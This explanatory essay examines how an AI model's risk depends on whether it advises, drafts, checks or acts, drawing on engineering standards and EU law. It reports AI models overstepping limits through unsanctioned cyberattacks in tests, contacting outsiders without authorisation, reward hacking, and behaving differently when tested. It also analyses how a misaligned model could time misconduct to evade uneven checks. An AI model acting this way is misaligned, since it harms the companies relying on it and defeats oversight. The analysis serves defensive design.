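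By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unsanctioned activity in GPT-6 Astra than in the two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI replies that the attacks were still outside the task AISI had set.

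A test is another position, in which the output goes to an evaluator and nobody acts on it. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its failure rate in tests may not hold in other positions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked a choice the model made to a sense of being tested, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

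All of this concerns cybersecurity exercises, and AISI does not claim that the results extend to other work. Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, all in cybersecurity tests built by one partner, and nothing else as severe. An accounts office therefore has no reason to expect a 60% failure rate, but it has reason to distrust any rate it measured by asking the model questions.

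### What safety training carries over

One explanation for the gap between answers and actions is that developers do much of their safety training on conversations. If every training example is a question from a user, a model that has learned to be honest gives the same answers in training as one that has learned to be honest only when a user asks it something. The two behave differently only when the work is something other than answering a user's questions.

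Anthropic researchers produced a model that behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained the model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as sabotaging work. The researchers then gave it standard safety training with chat-style prompts, which corrected its behaviour only in the chat-like tests. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

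The model showed no problems in the chat tests, which is worrying for a company. A buyer who tried it only by talking to it would have learned little about what it did with tools.

Training a model to give good advice can also improve how it behaves when the choice is its own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

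The two experiments are hard to compare directly because MacDiarmid and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to cheat, so the safety training had to undo that. It may also matter that advice on a dilemma has to include reasons, which can apply to situations that look nothing like the example. An invoice model that has learned only to reject forged letterheads will miss a fraud with a genuine letterhead, while one that has learned why the company confirms a new account by telephone is more likely to catch both.

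Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is not confident that the problem is close to being solved. Its leader, Jack Lindsey, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A company could respond by training or testing the model on the exact job it will do. The result from Kutasov and colleagues points to a risk in the training. If the developer trains the model on cases that resemble the test, a good score is no longer evidence of how the model behaves in other cases, so the company needs to keep some of its own cases out of training and use them for testing.

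### When the model reports its employer

Safety training can also carry over in a way its developers did not plan. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested agents that had to summarise confidential company documents and write an internal log, in 128 scenarios across 16 fields such as finance, healthcare and aviation. In half of the scenarios, the documents revealed serious wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine. In the other half, the documents had the same format but contained only ordinary business results. The agents could also send emails, export documents and delete or change files. Each of 12 models ran every scenario five times.

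Google's Gemma-3-12B contacted someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a journalist, in 43.4% of the runs that involved wrongdoing, the highest rate of any model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so in only 0.3% of all runs. Gemma completed the logging task in about 99% of all runs, so a manager who checked only the logs would have thought it was reliable.

Safety training seems to cause much of this behaviour, but not all of it. With safety training largely removed, the rate of outside contact fell from 43.4% to 6.9% for Gemma and from 27.5% to 0.3% for Mistral-Small-24B. It did not fall for Llama-3.1-8B, and some other kinds of misbehaviour became more common in two of the four models.

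People can disagree about whether outside contact is an alignment failure at all. The agent broke the company's confidentiality to do something outside its assigned job, but a patient who would have received the expired medicine is better off because somebody told the regulator. The definition of an alignment failure used for the invoice model depends on what developers and users *legitimately* intend, and a company that wants to hide a danger to patients has no legitimate claim to the agent's silence. But a legitimate company may still want its staff and software to report through an internal ethics office first. Keluskar and colleagues do not choose between these values, but they argue that a company should at least be able to predict what its agents will do.

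A stronger reason for caution is that Gemma also contacted outsiders about harmless documents. It contacted outsiders in 26.4% of all runs, and half of the runs involved wrongdoing, so the rate with harmless documents must have been about 9%. Even someone who wants AI agents to expose fraud should not want one that contacts outsiders about one harmless file in eleven. The agent has seen only a few documents, and it cannot ask anyone what they mean.

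The models in this study are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, and another model wrote all the scenarios, so the failure rates are less useful than the mechanism behind them. Suppose the invoice model notices that a cleaning firm owned by the finance director's brother sends a bill every week for work that nobody has logged. As an adviser, it can only mention this to the clerk, who may know that the night porter lets the cleaners in. If it can act and has an email account, it can take the same concern to the tax authority. A model with no way to contact outsiders will never fail in this way, however it was trained.

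It would often be better for the model to ask someone with the authority to decide. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 91 prompts in which values conflicted, stakeholders disagreed or important information was missing. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised the problem and dealt with it properly, for example by asking whether the user had authorisation. The prompts were synthetic, and the researchers intended the test as an illustration. They also note that models can score lower on ordinary evaluations for asking, because a fluent answer looks more helpful. A developer who trains for high scores on such evaluations could end up with a model that seldom stops to check, which matters much more when its next step is a payment than when it is only replying in a chat.

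### A model that chooses its moment

So far the failure rate has varied with the form of the work. The rate of deliberate misconduct can also vary with how well the work is checked. Game theorists study this relationship with *inspection games*, in which one player decides where to check and the other decides where to break the rules.

Suppose the clerk has time to check 100 of the day's 400 payments and catches every wrong payment among those. Half the payments go out in the morning and half in the afternoon. The clerk, who is fresher before lunch, checks 90 in the morning and 10 in the afternoon. A payment's chance of being checked is then 45% in the morning, 5% in the afternoon and 25% on average.

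If the model lapses occasionally and at random times, the clerk's average catch rate of 25% is the right figure to use. If the model misbehaves on purpose and knows the clerk's habits, it does so in the afternoon, when the clerk catches 5%, so the 90 morning checks give no protection.

Uneven checking can also make misconduct more frequent. Let v be the value to the model of a wrong payment that nobody catches, L the cost to it of being caught, and q the chance of a check. Misbehaving pays if

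(1 − q)v > qL

which is the same as q < v / (v + L). If being caught costs three times what a success is worth, the threshold is 25%. By moving 40 checks from the morning to the afternoon, the clerk raises the lowest chance of a check to 25%, and misbehaving no longer pays at any time of day. With the original schedule, it pays every afternoon. The clerk does the same amount of checking in both cases, but the failure rate can be zero in one and high in the other. A loss calculation that treats the failure rate and the escape share as separate numbers misses this.

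Catching the model once should stop the wrong payments, because the company would switch it off. But the number it makes before then depends heavily on how often the clerk checks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being checked, the model makes an average of 19 wrong payments before the clerk catches one. With a 25% chance, the average is three.

Checking every payment at the same rate is best only when the stakes are equal. Suppose half of the payments are for 1,000 euros and half for 9,000. If the clerk checks a quarter of each, an attempt on a large payment yields an average of 6,750 euros. If the clerk uses all 100 checks on the 200 large payments, the average falls to 4,500 euros, still well above the 1,000 euros from an unchecked small payment. The clerk would have to check about 178 large payments a day before checking any small ones made sense.

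The checks must also be hard to predict. If the model can predict that the clerk checks every payment above 5,000 euros, it can avoid those checks by splitting larger bills into smaller payments. A model that can distinguish tests from real work can similarly evade its evaluators by behaving well only during tests.

Nobody can yet measure v or L for a language model, or show that it weighs them at all, so the company can't calculate a safe rate of checking. It can still find its weakest check and strengthen that one first. This makes sense even if the model has no hidden aims, because an agent that tries one route after another will also end up at the weakest barrier after the others stop it. In AISI's account, the agent that attacked the software project kept looking for a way through until something seemed to work.

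A misaligned model that holds several positions can also choose in which of them to misbehave. If a company lets it pay bills under 500 euros by itself and draft payments for the rest, deliberate misconduct would appear mainly among the small bills. A year of faultless drafts would then be poor evidence that the company can safely raise the limit. Some researchers therefore judge a deployment by assuming that the model is misaligned and asking whether the safeguards would still prevent serious harm.

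### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment in the company's models from misalignment that depends on the context. It considers severe, unnoticed pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but makes only the weaker claim that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. It also argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats, and about models used inside the company and by customers, so its argument already varies with the model's position.

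Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The Mythos 5 results show why this is hard to rule out, since an evaluator who had only asked the model about harming the maintainer would often have got the right answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

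METR, an independent evaluation group, examined the argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

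If the invoice model is safe because it would bungle a six-week fraud, the company has to repeat the assessment whenever it upgrades the model, since a more capable one might succeed. A payment limit in the banking software keeps working after an upgrade, provided that the new model cannot change it.

METR's estimate also covers only catastrophes. A model could lose an accounts office 400,000 euros a year without affecting it.

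## How do engineering standards set requirements by position?

A company can't measure its invoice model's failure rate precisely, and a rate measured in one position may not hold in another. Engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary software decades ago, so several of their standards set requirements according to what the software controls and who can still stop it.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the military's standard for finding and reducing hazards in its equipment. It normally defines risk as a combination of how severe an accident would be and how probable it is. But the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine, and engineers can't estimate it from past data because they usually write software for one application. For software, the standard therefore combines severity with how much control the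 software has over the equipment.

GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists a September 2023 amendment to the 2012 text as the current version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon presentation, say the amendment dealt with civilian harm. By then a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, but there would be a new version, 882F, only if the group recommended it and its superiors approved. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the defence industry association NDIA pointed out that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to military purchasing, hazards from AI must still go through the same assessment as any others.

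### Five degrees of control

The standard has four levels of severity. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents start at $100,000 in losses, and anything smaller is negligible. Engineers cross these levels with five categories of control to get a score from 1, the strictest, to 5:

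| Control category | Role of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards for each known hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
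| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides information that matters for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The semi-autonomous category also includes some software that only displays information. Suppose a display warns that a boiler is about to burst, and the operator has to open a valve at once. If the warning is missing or late, the boiler bursts, so the display is in the same category as software that runs the boiler under an independent safeguard.

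The score determines how much safety work the developers have to do. For a score of 1, they analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. For a score of 2, they can skip the analysis of the code, and for a score of 3, they can also skip the analysis of the design. For a score of 4, they only have to test the software's safety, and for a score of 5, they do not have to do any safety work.

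Developers who skip the work may still be able to keep the software. For a score of 1, the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or record the risk as high and prepare a formal case for accepting it. The recorded risk is serious for a score of 2, medium for 3 and low for 4.

The software's degree of control makes the most difference when an accident would be critical, because each control category then has its own score. An independent safeguard does not relax the requirements for software that could cause a catastrophe. Even fully autonomous software needs only safety tests if the worst outcome is negligible.

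### The invoice model in the matrix

The standard is for military equipment, but its money thresholds allow it to be tried on the accounts office. A single wrong payment of 5,000 euros is negligible, so the model would score 4 in every position and need only safety tests. But the standard counts a series of events as one accident. If the model changed every supplier's bank details and 400 payments of 5,000 euros went to a fraudster, the company would lose 2 million euros in a day, a critical loss under the standard. After a working week the loss would be 10 million, around the threshold for a catastrophic one. Checking the accounts daily could therefore lower the severity.

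Suppose the hazard is critical. A model that *acts* is autonomous and scores 1 if nothing can stop its payments in time. If the company delays each payment and someone independent checks the queue, the model is semi-autonomous and scores 2.

A model that *drafts* fits the redundant fault tolerant category and scores 3, because the clerk has to complete each payment. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) interprets this category to mean that no action can start without outside agreement. A clerk who approves everything gives that agreement but provides no safeguard, so if the company has no other safeguard, the drafting model belongs in the autonomous category.

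The standard gives another reason not to rely on approval alone. It ranks ways of reducing risk from most to least effective: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding engineered safeguards, adding warnings, and using procedures and training. For critical and catastrophic hazards, the Department of Defense advises against using only procedures, training, signs and protective equipment. An instruction to read each draft is a procedure, so it ranks below an engineered safeguard such as a payment limit in the banking software.

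A model that *advises* seems to fit the influential category, which scores 4. However, that category covers "safety-related" information, and the standard uses that term only for marginal and negligible accidents. Information for critical decisions falls under the redundant fault tolerant category, which scores 3, provided that several independent safeguards exist. The adviser therefore scores 3 or 4, depending on how strictly an analyst reads the definitions.

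*Checking* has no category of its own. If the checker must alert the clerk before the money is sent, it resembles the boiler display and scores 2, so it needs more analysis than the drafting model. The matrix doesn't account for how often a checker encounters a fault, so it is a poor guide to the average loss, but it is sensible to use when a single missed fault could cost millions.

A company that uses one model in several positions has to decide which score applies. When several parts of a system share a function, Tran and colleagues give that function the strictest category of any of those parts. Under this rule, if the invoice model both advises and acts, it would count as autonomous even when it only advises. Their rules allow functions in separate physical components to have different categories, but moving a copy of the model to another server would not remove a slant it acquired in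 training.

### Why checkers count as critical

NASA's definition of safety-critical software includes software that causes a hazard and software that mitigates one, limits the damage, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. A program that shuts off an overheating engine is therefore safety-critical even if it has no part in running the engine. The Department of Defense's definition similarly includes anything engineers install to mitigate a catastrophic or critical hazard.

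NASA also sorts software into classes from A, for human spaceflight, to F, which includes ordinary finance programs. Safety-critical software must be in class D or higher, even if it would otherwise belong in a lower class. An accounts office could likewise set the requirements for a checker according to what depends on it. Even a model that only compares two account numbers becomes critical if the company relies on it instead of confirming new accounts by telephone.

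### Splitting one requirement between two parts

Making both the worker and the checker meet the strictest requirement is expensive. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sometimes allows developers to split the requirement between them. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where a fault could cause it, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

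That last factor is close to the escape share. The standard's guidance treats a hazard as simply controllable if at least 99% of people could avoid harm, normally controllable if at least 90% could, and difficult to control otherwise. The clerk rejects only half of the model's bad advice, which is far below the 90% threshold.

Developers can meet a grade D requirement with two parts at grade B, with one at C and one at A, or with one at D and another that has no safety grade. The split is valid only if each part can meet the safety requirement by itself and the two are independent enough that no single cause defeats both.

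Civil aviation has a similar rule. Tran and colleagues write that engineers may move an aircraft function from the strictest level to the next one down if they divide it into several redundant, independent parts. However, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a proposal to use the automotive standard for military vehicles, notes that the automotive and military standards' risk levels do not directly align.

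Tran and colleagues give six conditions for independent controllers. The controllers must receive data from different sources, decide, act and operate separately, be developed separately, and fail separately. Two language models could meet some of these conditions. For example, the drafter could read the invoice while the checker reads only the supplier's own records. But developers train different models on similar data, and the models often choose the same wrong answers, so it is doubtful that they meet the conditions on development and failure.

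Splitting a strict requirement equally between two language models is therefore hard to justify. The company could instead assign the whole requirement to a rule in the banking software. If the rule blocks every payment to an account that the supplier has not confirmed by telephone, the company does not need to trust the model to recognise a fraudulent account.

### A complex controller and a simple one

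The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to control systems. A complex controller does the normal work while a simple, thoroughly verified one stands by. A switch monitors the system and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers must verify the simple controller, the switch and the point at which it hands over, but they don't have to prove that the complex controller is correct.

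In the accounts office, the language model would be the complex controller. The simple controller would be a short program that holds a payment and passes it to the clerk. The switch would check whether the supplier has confirmed the account, whether the amount matches the order, and whether the month's payments are still below a limit. These checks would have to happen before the transfer, because no simple program can retrieve the money once a fraudster has emptied the account.

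This works well for payments because the company has 30 days to pay and can safely hold an invoice. Other jobs have no such fallback. For example, a hospital cannot safely stop a ventilator while someone investigates.

The arrangement also needs a simple way to recognise danger. A short program can compare account numbers, but it can't decide whether 40 euros is a fair settlement for a damaged pallet. If the company uses another language model to decide, that model may still catch errors, but the switch is no longer simple enough to verify, which was the main advantage of Simplex.

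### Advice in medicine

Medical regulators have long had to grade software that only provides information. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from an international forum of device regulators, proposes four categories, with IV the highest. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the information is for:

| Purpose of the information | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
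|---|---|---|---|
| Treating or diagnosing | IV | III | II |
| Driving the next clinical step | III | II | I |
| Only informing | II | I | I |

Information that *treats or diagnoses* leads to immediate or near-term action. Information that *drives* clinical management guides the next test or treatment, for example by identifying early signs of a disease. Information that *informs* lists options or presents relevant facts but does not lead to action soon.

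Two of the forum's examples concern skin lesions that may be cancerous. Software that identifies a lesion as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs a lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the other information a doctor uses, is in category III. The disease and the patient can be the same in both cases, but the second program leaves more of the decision to the doctor.

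The forum also considers who receives the information. It treats a serious condition as critical if people without medical training use the software without a specialist's support. When software has several uses, the forum, like Tran and colleagues, applies the strictest category, so a program for both serious and non-serious conditions takes the higher one.

However, the categories depend on the manufacturer's statement of intended use. The forum recognises that safety also depends on how heavily users rely on the software and whether they can detect its errors, but neither directly affects the category. A doctor who accepts every suggestion from a program meant only to inform therefore puts it in a more dangerous position without changing its category. The categories are also a shared vocabulary rather than binding law. IMDRF (2025) has since published a more detailed document on software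 risks, which refers back to them.

US law draws a sharper line, between software that counts as a medical device and software that doesn't. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets that line. Software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
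- It works with medical information about the patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports the professional's decision and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

The fourth condition excludes software for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. For instance, the FDA distinguishes software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from software that predicts one in the next 24 hours, which it still regulates as a device. The same reasoning counts against relying on a clerk who has fifteen seconds per payment.

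The FDA used to be stricter about software that gives only one recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency softened this position in a revision on 6 January 2026, and the FDA kept the change when it replaced that version on 29 January. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

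This leniency can extend to drafts. Software may turn a radiologist's findings into a proposed report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews, revises and finalises it. The radiologist has already interpreted the scan, and so has some independent basis for judging the draft. If the software also analyses the scan itself, it is a device.

The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used, how well it performed in studies, and what information is missing about the patient. This should make review easier, but it does not ensure that anyone reviews well. Inaccurate scores misled the clinicians in the respiratory-failure experiment even though the clinicians could read the cases themselves.

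### What carries over to language models

Grading software without knowing its failure probability suits language models well. Even after 300 runs without misconduct, the company cannot conclude that a model fails less than once in a thousand cases, but it can find out which accounts the model can pay and who can stop a payment. It can also apply the rule that a checker is as critical as the hazard it controls.

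The requirement to analyse code is much harder to apply to a language model. Engineers can read the program that connects the model to the bank, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can review line by line. A model with a score of 1 would therefore probably fail this requirement. Under the military standard, somebody would then have to formally accept a high risk, or the company could change the model's position. If the hazard is critical, moving the model from acting without safeguards to drafting with effective ones changes its score from 1 to 3. A score of 3 requires analysis of the requirements and architecture, but not the code.

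The standards also assume that engineers can list what each function does and how it could cause harm. This is harder for a language model, which can write an email, a program or a legal argument in response to the same kind of request. The company can still limit what an acting model does by giving it only three commands: pay, hold and ask. It can't limit advice this way, because free text can mislead a clerk in too many ways to list. The engineering approach is therefore easier to apply to a model that acts through a few tools than to one that advises, although acting usually has more direct consequences.

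Deliberate misconduct is a further problem. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as unintentional harm. A payment diverted by a misaligned model might still count, since nobody at the company intended it, but the recommended analysis is mainly a search for defects. Unlike a defect, a model that works against its instructions might look for the least protected part of the system, which would make the score of 5 dangerous. If the company decides that a model that only formats reports has no safety impact, it does no safety work on that model, and the model could hide an instruction in a report that the payment agent later reads.

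## How does the law treat a system's place in a decision?

European law also exempts some AI systems from strict requirements because they have too little influence on a decision. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, two kinds of system can be *high-risk*. The first is AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second is AI with a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

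High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider of a system with a listed use can avoid the requirements if the system qualifies for an exemption in Article 6(3).

Paying suppliers is not on the list, so if the invoice model is used only for that, it is outside the high-risk rules in every position and would not need an exemption. This holds even if it pays without approval and loses 400,000 euros a year, as the rules are mainly meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. But if the model checked the clerk's payments and the company used the results to appraise the clerk, it could become high-risk, because evaluating workers' performance is a listed use.

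### Four exemptions

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission reads Article 6. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* expects national authorities to start from them. It reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December.

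A system qualifies for an exemption if it does one of these things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
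- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files that a person will assess later.

Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. But no exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. This rules out an exemption for much of what an employer would want from a hiring model.

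The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. This use could fall under the third exemption, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. The exemption still applies to a similar system that audits past decisions using only anonymised data.

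### What counts as a small role

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it to do, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight to avoid the requirements. According to the European Commission, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. This rule is sensible because a clerk can easily end up approving every draft.

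Whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. Suppose an official is deciding on an application for public benefits. A system that finds the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines may be exempt, because it does not analyse the application. A system that recommends a decision is not exempt, even if the official can reject the recommendation. By this standard, the exemption covers general information but not most advice on individual cases.

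Sorting counts as procedural if it doesn't involve a value judgement. A system that files visa documents under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" may be exempt, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably isn't, because those labels affect what the official reads.

A checking system counts as improving finished work only if it does not change its substance. It may flag errors and contradictions or link each conclusion to its evidence, but it may not propose a substantially different answer. The exemption for detecting patterns allows a checker a little more influence. It may compare a completed decision with earlier ones and explain any discrepancy, and a person may then change the decision after a proper review. But the checker may not work out criteria from the earlier decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.

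This limit encourages providers to build checkers that report problems and leave people to fix them. The experiment with pilots in icing conditions somewhat supports this design, since wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports. But the exemption has a weakness. If an employer has long undervalued applicants with foreign degrees, a system that looks for departures from past decisions will flag a recruiter who starts treating them fairly.

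### Systems that work together

A provider could try to avoid the rules by dividing a system into small parts and describing each as a narrow task. One part might extract skills from a CV, another compare them with the job, and a third sort the results. The European Commission therefore treats AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so the parts cannot use the exemptions separately. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. A part can remain exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision.

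The automotive standard is more lenient about splitting, but it requires the parts to be independent. In a chain of hiring agents, the later agents may pass along the first one's mistake.

Language models raise a further problem because developers sell them for almost any kind of work. If a provider presents a model as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, and the model counts as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider advertises them. A company that buys a model that isn't high-risk and uses it for a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations.

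### Hiring in four positions

Suppose the company from the invoice example gets 200 applications for an accounts clerk job, and a recruiter has to choose ten people to interview. The table applies the draft guidelines to a language model that helps the recruiter, assuming that each task stands alone and that the exempt versions do no profiling. Several entries follow the Commission's examples, and the rest are inferences from them.

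| Position | Probably high-risk | Probably exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Tells the recruiter which applicants are a good fit | Finds the employment rules that apply to the vacancy |
| Draft | Prepares a shortlist of ten for approval | Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications the recruiter has set |
| Check | Proposes a different shortlist from the recruiter's | Flags contradictions in the recruiter's finished report |
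| Act | Rejects applicants without asking anyone | Books interviews for the applicants the recruiter has chosen |

A system's position does not determine its classification, since every position appears in both columns. A model that books interviews may act without approval, but it does not affect who gets one. A model that only advises a recruiter on who is a good fit can determine who gets the job if the recruiter follows the advice.

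Small changes can determine whether a system is exempt. The European Commission would exempt a system that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen, but not one that chooses the qualifications itself, because that choice affects who can succeed. A system that checks a professional licence number against an official register may be exempt if it only reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed". An interview-booking tool would probably lose its exemption if a company bought it as part of a linked system that also shortlists candidates.

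The Commission sometimes considers how people actually use a system rather than its formal place in a decision. In one of its examples, a tool checks job applicants' backgrounds and rates them as low, medium or high risk. A person formally reviews each file, but recruiters with many applications may set aside the files of applicants rated high risk before anyone reads them. The Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances, and it rules out an exemption because the tool profiles applicants.

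Providers classify their own systems, and must do so before selling them. At that point they can describe how a recruiter should use a system, but they cannot know how much time a particular recruiter will have for each shortlist. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can later check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements.

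### When the rules apply

Few of these obligations have started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

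One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. If a provider follows these standards, authorities presume that its system complies with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management for providers, had appeared by then and that the others were still in development.

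A system on the market before the new date falls under the high-risk obligations only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting those obligations, as long as its design did not change significantly. The exemption may not last long for a language model that the developer replaces every few months.

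The amendment kept the registration of exempted systems but simplified the information that providers must submit. It also narrowed the product route. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, explains that AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or quality control is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A model that a factory relies on to spot cracked brake discs could therefore still count as a safety component, even if its job is described as quality control, because a missed crack could endanger people.

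### A score that counted as a decision

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. Under European data protection law, a system's treatment can depend instead on how recipients use its output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. On a narrow reading, a company could avoid this restriction by having a person make the final decision.

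The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores when they decide on loans. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

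According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Bank staff may have been involved, but they rarely changed the outcome.

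The court was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score. The bank might have to explain its decision, but it generally would not have the information, as Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* notes. The ruling puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has that information. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22.

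The ruling comes close to treating SCHUFA's score according to its effective position. The score is formally advice to the bank, but in practice a low score determines the bank's decision. The same reasoning could apply to a recruitment agency that sends an employer a suitability score for each applicant, if the employer rejects nearly everyone with a low score. This is an inference, since the ruling was about credit.

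As with the clerk's approvals, a high rate of agreement does not prove that staff rely on the score. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. The bank could test how much they rely on the score by giving them the files without it. If they approve 40, the score is changing many decisions, but if they still refuse 97, it is changing few.

The court's test also makes a provider's obligations depend on how its customers use the score. Two banks can buy the same score, and one may treat it as final while the other treats it as one fact among many. The provider cannot tell from the score how each bank uses it, so it would have to ask.

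### American tests of influence

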